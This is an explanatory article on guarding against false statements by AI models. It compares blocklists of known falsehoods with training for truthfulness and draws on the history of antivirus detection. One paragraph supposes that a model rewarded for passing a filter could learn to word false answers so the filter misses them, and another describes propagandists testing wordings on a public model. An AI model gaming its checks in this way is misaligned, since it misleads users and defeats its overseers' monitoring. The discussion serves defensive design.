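# Blocklists and Learned Generalization as Safeguards Against False Statements by AI Models

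## What is a blocklist of falsehoods, and what is the alternative?

A blocklist of falsehoods is a list of specific false statements with a filter that blocks an AI model's output if it matches an entry and lets all other output through. The list on its own is called a *catalogue*, and most catalogues pair each false statement with a correction. The *matcher* is the rule or program that decides whether a text counts as an instance of an entry.

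The alternative relies on *generalization*, the ability of a trained system to handle cases it was not trained on. A developer trains the model itself, or a monitor that checks its output, and hopes that the training also works for falsehoods nobody has listed. Makers of antivirus software faced a similar choice between recognising known malicious programs and detecting unknown ones by what they do. A developer can combine the two approaches, and several methods fall between them. How well any of them can work depends on where a model's false statements come from.

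### How a language model comes to say false things

A language model generates text one piece at a time, giving each possible next piece a probability and picking from the likely ones. Developers train it in two stages. During *pretraining*, they adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the probabilities fit a very large body of text. This teaches the model to imitate the text, so pretraining favors true statements only to the extent that the text is true. During *post-training*, they adjust the parameters again so that the model answers questions, follows instructions and avoids some kinds of output.

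Some false statements by AI models are copies of popular misconceptions. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) named these "imitative falsehoods", meaning false answers that have a high probability given the training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly and tested GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and several other models on them. When asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that they may develop arthritis. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models in a family generally did worst. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Paraphrasing the questions hardly changed the scores. This matters for a blocklist because it suggests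 that the error is tied to the subject and can appear in many wordings.

Other false statements are fabrications, such as invented dates, names and citations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Nobody had spread a myth about this birthday. A birthday is an arbitrary fact that a model cannot work out from patterns in other facts, but a model that has not learned it can still produce a date in the right format.

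Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on such errors after pretraining. For arbitrary facts, and with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. δ measures how poorly calibrated the model's probabilities are, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. With plenty of data, every term except s is small. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen exactly once to estimate how much is still unseen.

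The limit holds even if every sentence in the training text is true, so cleaning the text would remove copied misconceptions but not invented birthdays. But the limit does not explain every fabrication. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that references to books and articles tend to appear more than once in training data, so their argument gives no statistical reason for models to invent citations.

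The usual word for a fluent but unsupported false statement is *hallucination*. It fits fabrications best, although many authors use it for every kind of error. Some errors fit neither of the two kinds. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 questions, each with a description of a scientist that fits two candidates and a further fact that rules one of them out. Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% across eight model configurations, and models made many of these errors even when they answered separate questions about the relevant facts correctly. The paper's everyday example is a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. A blocklist could not usefully include "you should walk there", because the advice is wrong only as a reply to that question.

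### Filters, classifiers, embeddings and fine-tuning

An *output filter* is a separate program between the model and the user. It checks finished text and passes, blocks or replaces it, without changing the model. *Fine-tuning* changes the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The new parameters then affect every later answer, including answers on unrelated subjects.

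A *classifier* is a trained system that sorts its input into categories. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to estimate whether an answer is true, using about 22,000 answers to their questions, each labeled true or false. Its labels matched those of human graders for 90–96% of answers from models outside its training set. A matcher needs a classifier only to decide whether two sentences make the same claim, because it relies on a catalogue to determine whether the claim is true.

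An *embedding* turns a text into a vector, a long row of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they have nothing in common. A computer can quickly compare one vector with thousands of others, which makes embeddings attractive for searching a long list.

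### One false claim in five wordings

Suppose that a catalogue contains the invented entry "cold tea cures colour blindness". A model might express the claim in any of these ways:

- **A.** "Studies show that cold tea cures colour blindness."
- **B.** "COLD TEA cures color-blindness!"
- **C.** "Drinking chilled tea makes colour blindness go away."
- **D.** "After a month of three iced teas a day, most people can tell red from green again."
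- **E.** "In Hartmann's 2019 Oslo trial, chilled oolong restored normal colour vision in 61% of patients."

The trial in E never took place, so E combines a listed misconception with fabricated details. A sixth sentence, "It is not true that cold tea cures colour blindness", is true and should not be blocked.

| Method | A | B | C | D | E | True correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | stops | passes | passes | passes | passes | stops |
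| Pattern match | stops | stops | passes | passes | passes | stops |
| Nearest neighbour by embedding | stops | stops | stops | passes | passes | stops |
| Same-claim classifier | stops | stops | stops | stops | passes | passes |
| Fine-tuning on the catalogue | rarer | rarer | rarer | perhaps rarer | uncertain | still appears |
| General truthfulness training | rarer | rarer | rarer | rarer | depends on guessing | still appears |

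The results in the first two rows follow from the letters alone. The other rows show the results expected from a sensible set-up, and a different cut-off or training run could change several of them.

**Exact string match** checks whether the output contains an entry exactly as written. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety service includes a filter of this general type, which holds up to 10,000 terms of up to 128 characters each. In Microsoft's instructions, the sample entry "bleed" blocks a threat of violence. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also offers exact-match word filters, and a separate tool for blocking topics. Customers use such lists mainly for unwanted words. A short false claim would fit into 128 characters, but changing one letter would get it past the filter. The filter would also block a correction that repeats the claim word for word.

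**Pattern match** replaces the fixed string with a template, usually a *regular expression*, which is a compact notation for a family of strings. Azure OpenAI lets the customer choose between an exact match and a regular expression for each entry, according to Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI*. A pattern that ignores capitals, accepts "color" and allows a hyphen catches B. Its author could add "chilled" and "iced", but would have to think of every synonym beforehand, and C also changes the verb.

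**Nearest neighbour by embedding** converts the output and all entries into vectors, finds the closest entry and blocks the output if the similarity exceeds a cut-off. This should block C, which shares its subject and most of its meaning with the entry. D probably scores lower because it mentions neither blindness nor a cure. Fact-checkers already use scored matches. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes the Database of Known Fakes, a catalogue of debunked claims. The database compares the first 100 characters of a text with its entries and shows the user any match that scores over 40, with a link to the debunking article.

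Two sentences on the same subject can contradict each other and still score as very similar. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Nine embedding models gave the paraphrase similarities of 0.82 to 0.95 and the negation 0.93 to 0.97. The negation scored higher in eight of the models and tied with the paraphrase in the ninth. This is only one example, and over a larger set of near-equivalent pairs the paraphrase was closer in about 77% of cases. Still, a similarity cut-off low enough to catch C will often catch the correction too.

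*When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that find an existing fact-check for a claim that users have altered through typos, capitalization, swapped names, dialect or a complete rewrite. The paper argues that a good system should also find the fact-check when the claim has been negated, because the same fact-check settles both the claim and its denial. A blocklist that uses such a system will therefore block the denial of a falsehood along with the falsehood itself.

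**A same-claim classifier** takes the two sentences together as input. Running it on every entry in a long catalogue takes a lot of computation, so a common design first uses embeddings to shortlist entries, then runs the classifier on those. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) uses this design to judge whether a research idea is new. Its system retrieves the nearest ten to forty earlier claims, and a language model rates how fully each one covers the new claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (full coverage). On a tea catalogue, the entry that D restates would get onto the shortlist, since the shortlist takes the nearest entries however low their scores, and a capable model should recognise iced tea and red-green vision as the same claim. The correction should pass because it asserts the opposite. E is harder to judge because it names one drink and one trial. It might well get a 3, which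 means partial coverage with important details differing. Lowering the blocking threshold to 3 would stop E, but also true sentences that merely overlap with an entry. The classifier also cannot catch a match if the shortlist leaves out the right entry. Magomere and colleagues found that even a strong second stage could not fully make up for what the first had missed.

**Fine-tuning on the catalogue** uses no matcher. The developer trains the model on the entries and their corrections, which makes the model less likely to produce the claim about tea. The claim is marked "rarer" in the table because nothing blocks it if the model still produces it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the effect extends to D and E, whose words and details appear nowhere in the training examples.

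**General training for truthfulness** uses no catalogue of falsehoods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare or rate answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Kalai and colleagues cite this and two related methods as having reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A to D belong in that group. The made-up trial in E is different, because the way developers score models favours guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for *abstention*, an answer such as "I don't know". On such a test, a wrong answer scores no worse than abstaining, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

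They propose stating a confidence level t in the question and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and minus t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. If a model has probability p of being right, its average score from answering is p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, also penalises wrong guesses, and it separately reports how often a model guesses wrongly when it lacks the answer. This is useful because a well-informed model may still guess often. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy on this test, but accuracy does not measure whether a model guesses or abstains on questions it cannot answer.

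*PhantomBench* (2026) tested six openly available models on questions about non-existent concepts. They hallucinated on 33.4% of questions about what a concept means, but on only 16.2% of questions about whether it exists. Abstention has a drawback too, because the models that abstained most on invented concepts tended to abstain more on real ones.

### One catalogue, two uses

People who propose "a list of known falsehoods" may mean a filter or a set of training data, and the two work differently. A filter checks the list each time the model answers. Its operator can see which entry caused a block and delete it if it was a mistake. According to Microsoft's instructions, an edit usually takes effect within five minutes. The filter doesn't change the model's tendency to produce a listed claim, so it can block the claim only when the matcher recognizes it.

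A developer who uses the catalogue as training data changes the model before anyone asks it a question. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) call one version of this "model immunization" in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. This approach needs no matcher, and its effect may extend beyond the listed claims, but deleting an entry from the catalogue doesn't remove its effect on the trained model. Unlike filtering, training also risks teaching the model the falsehoods. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false can lead a model to treat the claim as true.

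Catalogues can also serve as tests for models. For example, NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* draws test prompts from the company's list of false claims. A developer who trains and tests a model on the same entries cannot tell generalization from memorization. Distinguishing them requires a *held-out test*, which uses claims kept out of the training set.

### Four tests for a safeguard

A blocklist's *coverage* is the share of a model's false statements that express claims on the list. If a model makes 1,000 false statements in a week and 50 of them express listed claims, coverage is 5%, however many entries the list has. For a method without a list, the corresponding figure is the share of unlisted falsehoods that it prevents.

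*Resistance to rewording* concerns claims on the list. Wording D rewords the tea entry, so a filter that lets it through has failed on rewording, not coverage. Hartmann's 61% is a gap in coverage, because no one could have listed the figure before the model invented it.

*False positives* are true or harmless texts that the safeguard stops, like the correction in the example. A trained model can make the same mistake by refusing a legitimate question about tea and eyesight. False positives lower *precision*, the share of stopped texts that should have been stopped.

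*Upkeep* is the work of keeping a safeguard accurate as facts and rumours change. Even a small, carefully written set of questions needs it. *DISCO* (2025) uses a revised edition of TruthfulQA from which the original authors had removed outdated questions. The revised edition has 791 questions, down from 817 in the first edition.

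## What did computer security learn from signature detection, and does the lesson carry over?

Antivirus software began as a blocklist. It checked files against a list of *signatures*, fixed patterns that each identify one known piece of malicious software (*malware*), and reported any match. Virus writers found ways to remove these patterns. The antivirus industry added other detection methods but kept its signature lists. How much of this applies to false statements by AI models depends on how similar the two problems are.

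### How a scanner finds a known virus

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) described how companies such as Symantec, where Nachenberg worked, dealt with early viruses. The first viruses to infect program files spread exact copies of themselves. When researchers received a new virus, they looked for a sequence of machine instructions that appeared in every copy and was unique to that virus. They added those bytes to the scanner, which searched every program on the computer for them. This method is exact string match, the simplest one in the tea example, applied to machine code.

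Six years before the article, only a handful of PC viruses existed. By November 1996, virus writers had produced more than 10,000 for DOS, then the main PC operating system. Searching every file for every signature became too slow, so antivirus makers narrowed the search. Most viruses attached themselves to the beginning or end of a program and took up less than 4 kilobytes, so a scanner could find most of them by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each program. Later scanners started at the program's first instruction and followed any jump from there, because a virus usually had to take control at that point.

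### How viruses lost their fixed pattern

An *encrypted* virus stores its main code, the *body*, in scrambled form, along with a short routine that unscrambles it when the program runs. Most encrypted viruses used a new key for each infection, so the bytes of the body differed from copy to copy. The unscrambling routine stayed the same, so scanners could search for that instead. But the routines were short, and a short signature is more likely to turn up in a harmless program. To reduce these false positives, Symantec's scanner ran a second check when it found a suspicious routine, trying several simple ways of unscrambling the rest of the file to see whether it contained a known virus.

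*Polymorphic* viruses change the unscrambling routine too. Each one carries a *mutation engine*. For every infection, the engine writes a new routine that does the same job with different instructions. According to Nachenberg, some engines could generate "billions of billions of billions" of routines, far too many to list. At first, researchers wrote a separate detection program for each of the more complex engines. Writing these programs took a lot of skilled work, and they were prone to mistaking legitimate software for a virus.

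*Emulation* was a better solution. The scanner runs the suspect program inside a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and lets the virus unscramble itself. At intervals, the scanner searches the simulated memory for signatures of the virus's body, which is the same in every copy. Emulation therefore made signature lists effective again. It also reduced false positives, because the scanner matched the constant body instead of the variable unscrambling routine. A virus writer might spend months on a mutation engine for which a researcher with an emulator could add detection in minutes or hours.

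It is hard to decide when to stop emulating a program. Emulating each program for five minutes would catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no user would wait that long. If the scanner stopped after 15 instructions, it would miss viruses that start with instructions that do nothing. Nachenberg compared the decision to the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved that no program can solve this problem in every case.

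By the time of Ször and Ferrie's *Hunting for Metamorphic* (2001), most antivirus products could deal with polymorphic viruses fairly easily. The paper is about *metamorphic* viruses, which need no unscrambling routine and have no constant body. Some only rearrange fixed parts. A virus with ten subroutines can put them in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, but search strings can still find the subroutines. Others also change their instructions and insert useless ones, so no fixed string identifies the virus in the file or in memory, and emulating it never reveals a common form. Perriot's *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization* therefore explored simplifying a virus's code before trying to recognise it.

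| Type of virus | What stays the same in every copy | How scanners responded |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | the whole virus | search for a string of its bytes |
| Encrypted | the unscrambling routine, and the body once unscrambled | search for the routine, then check the body |
| Polymorphic | the body once unscrambled | emulate the program, then search its memory |
| Metamorphic | what the virus does | write a special procedure, or simplify the code |

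### Why no detector can be perfect

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had already shown that no scanner can be right about every program. Suppose a procedure D always determines correctly whether a program is a virus, meaning that it infects other programs. Someone could then write a program that runs D on itself, infects other programs if D returns "not a virus", and does nothing if D returns "virus". D is wrong in both cases, so no such procedure can exist.

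Cohen applied the same argument to variants. No procedure can always determine whether two programs are equivalent, because each program could run the procedure and then act differently if the answer is "equivalent". He also argued that observing behaviour does not solve this, because viruses use the same operating system services as legitimate programs. His example was a *compiler*, a program that turns source code into runnable software. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus under his definition, even though it is a legitimate program.

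Scanners can still be useful despite these results. Cohen pointed out that for any given virus, there is a detector that catches it, though no detector catches every virus. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) recommends aiming for solutions that work well in practice, even if nothing can work in theory.

The proof does not apply to ordinary false statements because it requires a program that can run the detector and act on the result, which a sentence cannot do. Someone could write a sentence that every filter gets wrong, such as "This filter will block this sentence", which is true if the filter blocks it and false if the filter lets it through. But a model has little reason to produce such a sentence. A perfect filter for falsehoods is still impossible, because nobody knows the truth about everything.

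### Judging programs by what they do

Signatures cannot identify malware that no researcher has seen. *Heuristic* scanners try to do so by giving a file points for suspicious features, such as encrypted code or an unusual combination of system functions, and flagging it if the total exceeds a threshold. According to Rutgers University's course notes on malware, the threshold is hard to set because many legitimate programs are also compressed or encrypted, and a threshold low enough to catch carefully written malware will flag some of them.

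*Behavioural detection* classifies a program by its actions. One method is to run the program in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment, and record which files it changes and which network addresses it contacts. Rewriting malware's code does little to evade this kind of detection, because the program still has to do the same harmful things. Ransomware, for example, still has to encrypt the victim's files. Malware authors responded with programs that do nothing harmful when they detect a sandbox.

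*Anomaly detection* is a form of behavioural detection that records normal behaviour and reports anything different, so it needs no examples of attacks. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, tried this with *system calls*, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. They took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones.

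Their method slides a window along a recording of normal system calls and stores in a database which calls follow which, and at what distance. It then checks a new recording for pairs that are not in the database. In the paper's small example, the normal recording has eight calls, and the method pairs each call with up to three that follow it, which gives 18 pairs. Changing only the fourth call creates four pairs that are not in the database, a mismatch rate of 22%.

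Forrest and colleagues used this method on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 varied test messages, which produced over 1.5 million system calls. With a window of six calls, the database needed only about 1,500 entries to describe them all. They also built a database for lpr, a printing program. The table gives typical mismatch rates for a window of 11 calls.

| Event | Result | Mismatch rate |
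|---|---|---|
| "sunsendmailcp" attack on sendmail | successful attack | 5.2% |
| "syslog" attack on sendmail, four runs | successful attack | 1.7–5.3% |
| "lprcp" attack on lpr | successful attack | 2.2% |
| "decode" attack on sendmail | successful attack | 0.3% |
| "sm5x" attack on sendmail | failed attack | 2.7% |
| "sm565a" attack on sendmail | failed attack | 0.6% |
| Two addresses forwarding mail to each other | innocent mistake | 2.3% |

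Every attack caused some mismatches, although the method had no information about any of the attacks. But the innocent mistake caused more mismatches than either the "decode" attack or one run of the "syslog" attack, so no single threshold would let the method report both of those attacks on sendmail and ignore the mistake.

The researchers also generated the normal behaviour themselves, and they warned that any legitimate variation they had left out would cause false positives. Their method did not allow for normal behaviour to change over time. In a follow-up paper, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji also recorded normal behaviour in a live user environment.

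In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson observed that researchers had published many learned anomaly detectors for computer networks, but few organisations were using any. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding things that do not. Normal network traffic is also so varied that most unusual activity is harmless. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and since attacks are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Even a correct alarm shows only that something is unusual, so the analyst still has to find out whether it is an attack. Finally, researchers had little realistic public data for testing their detectors.

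Machine learning is still far from universal in *security operations centres*, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) describes rules as the predominant approach and cites a study in which only 10% of participating centres used monitoring tools based on AI or machine learning. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) also finds that rules remain dominant in practice. According to that paper, the centres care that analysts can understand a rule and adjust it to their own systems.

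### Why products still ship signatures

Signature detection is fast, and a match is easy to act on because it identifies the malware by name and rarely occurs in legitimate software. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares eleven types of detection system. The oldest uses 29 rules that check each event on its own, which takes about one microsecond per event and requires no memory of earlier ones. Such rules miss anything that is abnormal only in context.

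A more important reason is that attackers reuse their tools. Teuwen and Zambon (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, studied the rules that a commercial security operations centre used for two customers, an educational institution and an IT company. Over 390 days, the centre reported 42 incidents in which at least one step of an attack had succeeded. Rules listing domain names that malware uses to contact its operators helped detect 32 of these incidents. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from that number, because the sensors at the larger customer mainly captured requests for domain names.

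New and old rules both proved useful. Four of the incidents triggered only rules less than eight days old, and another ten triggered only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One of the old rules, last updated in 2014, describes the structure of the domain names that the Zeus malware generates. It detected an infection by different malware that generates similar names. So a signature that describes a feature several threats share can catch a threat that isn't listed.

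Of the centre's roughly 290,000 rules, only 791 produced an alert in the period, not counting rules meant only as background information. Cha, in *Anti-Malware*, cites a similar result for ClamAV, a free antivirus program. In a four-month study of malware in email at Carnegie Mellon University, less than 1% of ClamAV's signatures accounted for all the malware, but nobody knows in advance which signatures will be needed.

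Teuwen and Zambon found that broader rules, which match a more general characteristic, created significantly more unnecessary work for analysts. Such rules are also hard to write. For *How It's Made*, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) asked 60 people, mostly students, to write rules for detecting attacks in network traffic. The participants produced 3,146 valid rules. They could test each rule on some sample traffic, and the researchers also tested it on traffic hidden from them. Once a rule passed the visible tests, most participants did not consistently improve its results on the hidden ones, and some attempts to generalize made those results worse. Previous experience made no significant difference. Someone writing a blocklist of false claims from a few examples would probably have the same problem, and would notice it only with a held-out test.

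Modern products combine the methods. According to Rutgers University's notes, they let known safe files through, block known malware, and send the rest to heuristic analysis and, if necessary, a sandbox. *Adaptive Detection of Polymorphic Malware* (Swami, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of detection on 88 disguised variants of harmless test programs. Commercial antivirus engines, checking only the files, detected 34%. The researchers' own rules detected 74%, and software that monitors behaviour on the computer detected 76%. The three together detected about 92%, with a false positive rate of 3.5%.

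The test was small and probably overstates how well the rules work, since the researchers tuned them on the same variants. It may also understate how well the antivirus engines work, since they had to flag programs that did no harm. But the combination did better than any single method because the methods missed different variants. Combining safeguards against falsehoods should help in the same way, provided that they don't all fail on the same statements. For example, a filter and a trained monitor that rely on the same embeddings may miss many of the same falsehoods.

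### Most rewording is not evasion

Virus writers disguised their viruses to evade scanners, and Nachenberg attributes the growing complexity of viruses at least partly to the efforts of antivirus companies. By contrast, a model usually rewords a false claim because the user asked in a different way or random sampling led to different words, not because of a filter. For example, it may write "chilled tea" where the catalogue has "cold tea".

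This makes a filter's performance easier to predict. If a matcher recognises 90% of the listed claims in a representative sample of a model's answers, it should recognise about 90% next month too, as long as the model and its users stay much the same. An antivirus company cannot rely on its measurements in this way, because virus writers can test new variants against its scanner before releasing them.

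But fixed patterns fail on language even without an adversary, because a language model rewords things by default, while a virus writer has to build a mutation engine. A paraphrase is closer to a metamorphic virus than to a polymorphic one, since there may be no constant text underneath. Emulation works on polymorphic viruses because the computer has to unscramble the body before it can run, but a reader can understand a reworded claim without restoring the original wording. The nearest equivalent of an emulator is the same-claim classifier, which makes mistakes.

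A missed virus is also a bigger problem than a missed rewording of a false statement. Ször and Ferrie recall that most scanners at first missed some files infected by viruses built with an early mutation engine, in some cases as many as 10%. Because the surviving copies kept spreading, even a 10% miss rate could eventually leave every file on a computer infected and undetected. A false statement that gets past a filter can mislead its reader, and people may pass it on, but it does not make the model produce more false statements. A filter that stops 90% of the instances of a false claim therefore prevents about 90% of the model's repetitions of it, while the same detection rate might only delay a virus infection.

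Organised propaganda is different because the people behind it are adversaries, like virus writers. They can try many wordings of a false story on a public model, see which ones it repeats and concentrate on those. A user who wants the model to write disinformation can do the same. The history of malware is a good guide here, and a detection rate measured before a campaign may be of little use in predicting what happens once the campaign has adapted.

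A developer could also create this problem by accident. If training rewards a model for answers that pass a filter, it will reward false answers whose wording the filter does not recognise, as well as true ones. The model could then learn to produce more of these false answers. To detect this, the developer would need people or a separate system to check a sample of the answers that pass.

### Malware stays malicious, but facts change

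In November 2025, ClamAV (2025) announced that it would retire old signatures. Its list had been growing since 2002, and distributing it had become expensive. The maintainers chose signatures that had not matched anything in the data they receive for a long period. The two main files were 163 MB and 62 MB in September, and ClamAV reported that they were 85 MB and 22 MB after the change in December. The maintainers have promised to restore a signature if attackers start using the old malware again.

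The retired signatures had become less useful but were still correct. A program that encrypts people's files for ransom is still malware even if it has had no victims for ten years. The main drawback of keeping its signature on the list is that it uses some memory and download capacity.

An entry in a catalogue of falsehoods can become wrong. The statement "The United Kingdom has left the European Union" was false until 31 January 2020 and has been true since. A filter with the old entry would block a true statement, and if it showed users the old correction, it would replace that statement with a false one. Sometimes the fact stays the same but the evidence changes, as when a large trial overturns earlier medical advice. Many entries, such as those about historical dates, will rarely need revision.

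ClamAV's test for old signatures, which keeps those that still produce matches, would be unsafe for a catalogue of falsehoods. An outdated entry could produce many matches because the statement it blocks has become true and models make it often. The operator also has to check whether the statement is still false.

Security has a related problem when a signature identifies malware by an indirect sign. Teuwen and Zambon describe a rule that looks for a standard label in web requests from programs written in the Go language. Some malware uses this label, but so do harmless programs, and a single one of them can cause many alerts. The researchers recommend rules that describe the malicious action as directly as possible. Likewise, an entry in a blocklist of falsehoods should represent the false claim itself, because a rule that looks for "tea" near "colour blindness" will also block honest discussion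 of the subject.

### A false statement does not have to look unusual

A sandbox can detect malware because the program does something harmful, but a false statement may look exactly like a true one. DeepSeek-V3's wrong answers about Kalai's birthday, for example, were all ordinary dates. To detect such an error, a monitor has to compare the answer with a reliable source or find signs of guessing in how the model produced it. Looking for signs of guessing is the closest equivalent of behavioural detection, but it is less direct. A sandbox can observe the harmful act itself, such as ransomware encrypting files, while signs of guessing only indicate that an error is more likely.

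Flagging unusual statements would work badly because many falsehoods are not unusual. The popular misconceptions that Lin and colleagues studied are common in training text, so an anomaly detector would probably treat them as normal. Sommer and Paxson's warning that unusual activity is mostly harmless also applies to text, since the detector might flag a surprising scientific result.

Their argument is more encouraging for a classifier that learns from examples of both true and false statements. Machine learning is good at recognising things that resemble its training examples, such as a new wording of a familiar misconception. But an invented date may have nothing in common with earlier invented dates except that the model guessed them all.

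### A developer can retrain the source of the falsehoods

The developer of a model can change the model so that it produces fewer falsehoods, whereas an antivirus company cannot change the people who write viruses. Changing the model is more like repairing vulnerable software than scanning for malware. Two of the attacks that Forrest and colleagues tried on sendmail failed because one version of the operating system already had patches against them, and those patches worked whether or not a detector noticed the attack.

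Some repairs also protect against unknown attacks. Rutgers University's notes suggest that the most effective preventive measure may be to remove administrator rights from ordinary user accounts, because malware can do much less damage without those rights. Training a model to admit when it does not know something could have a similarly broad effect, reducing invented birthdays and invented citations without anyone having to list them.

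But retraining is less exact than a software patch. A patch can close a particular hole, and engineers can test whether the old attack still works. A retrained model may still produce the false statement in reply to a different question, and retraining can backfire, as Mayne and colleagues found. A filter is therefore still useful when the operator wants to block a listed claim immediately, or when the claim persists after training.

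Many operators cannot retrain the model they use. A company that rents access to another firm's model can often filter its answers but may be unable to change its parameters. It is then in much the same position as an antivirus company, but it must also measure its filter's performance again if the developer replaces the model with a version that makes different mistakes.

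## How much of what a model gets wrong can a list cover?

If p is the chance that a randomly chosen false answer expresses a given claim, a list's coverage is the sum of p over all the claims on it. A short list can therefore cover most of the falsehoods that users see, even if it leaves out nearly every falsehood that a model could produce.

Suppose a model makes 10,000 different false claims. If all of them are equally common, a list of 100 covers 1% of its false answers. But if the second most common claim appears half as often as the most common one, the third a third as often, and so on, a list of the top 100 covers 53% of the false answers and a list of the top 1,000 covers 76%.

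A short list works well for popular misconceptions, because many people ask about the same subjects and the model repeats the same myths. It works much less well for fabrications, because a model can give the wrong birthday for millions of people, with 364 possible wrong dates for each person.

### Estimating what a list leaves out

Nobody knows the true frequencies, but an operator can estimate coverage from a log of false answers. Suppose that people check a random sample of the model's answers, log the n false ones and put every claim in the log on a blocklist. If N1 is the number of distinct claims that appear in the log exactly once, then

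chance that the next false answer is unlisted ≈ N1/n

This is the *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The lower limit on invented birthdays rests on the same idea of Turing's. The estimate works because, if any one of the logged answers had arrived last, the list would have lacked its claim only if no other logged answer made it, which is true of N1 of the n answers.

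A claim with frequency p appears exactly once in n answers with probability n·p·(1 − p)^(n−1). The chance that it is absent from the first n − 1 answers and appears in the next is p·(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the same number divided by n. Summing over all claims shows that N1/n equals, on average, the chance of meeting an unlisted claim after n − 1 answers, whatever the frequencies are. Kalai and Vempala cite proofs that a single estimate is also likely to be close when n is large. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many logged answers.

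For example, if a log of 1,000 false answers contains 400 claims that appear once, about 40% of future false answers will make claims that aren't on the list, so the list covers about 60%. The same reasoning can show which entries provide that coverage. Suppose another 50 claims appear twice each, and 40 claims that appear more often account for the remaining 500 answers. If any of the 100 answers that make the twice-seen claims had arrived last, the log would already have contained its claim once. So about 10% of future false answers should make a claim that the log contains once.

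| Times the claim appears in the log | Distinct claims | Logged answers | Estimated share of future false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | unknown | 0 | 40% |
| Once | 400 | 400 | 10% |
| Twice or more | 90 | 600 | 50% |

The 90 repeated claims give about 50% coverage, and the other 400 entries add only 10 percentage points. An operator who has to research and write a correction for every entry might reasonably stop after those 90.

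Coverage is also an upper limit on what the filter can block. If the list covers 60% of false answers and the matcher recognises 90% of those, the filter stops 54% of false answers.

### When future errors do not resemble past ones

The estimate assumes that future false answers are independent draws from the same distribution as the logged ones. This assumption fails when news changes what the model gets wrong. Suppose an election takes place after the operator finishes the log, and 20% of the next week's false answers are about its result. None of those claims can be on the list. If the other 80% follow the old pattern, the unlisted share rises from 40% to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52%. The estimate from the old log is still 40%, so the operator will notice the change only by checking new answers. A new version of the model or a new group of users can have the same effect.

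The log can also be misleading. If one user asks the same question ten times and the model repeats its mistake, the false claim looks common even though only one person has seen it. Counting each claim once per conversation reduces this problem. People also have to recognise false answers before they can log them. Checkers who know the popular myths but overlook invented citations will produce a log with too many repeats, which makes the list's coverage look better than it is.

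The estimated coverage also depends on what counts as the same claim. If a model invents a trial of cold tea in Oslo and later one in Bergen, a strict matcher counts two claims that each appear once, while a loose matcher counts one repeated claim and so gives a higher estimate. The operator should therefore use the same matcher for the log as for the filter.

### Why fabrications are spread thin

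Kalai and Vempala apply the Good–Turing estimate to a model's training data instead of its errors. They consider arbitrary facts, such as where a person ate lunch last Tuesday and what they ate. If half of the posts about such lunches appear exactly once in the training data, the estimate is that about half of any further posts would describe lunches the training data does not mention.

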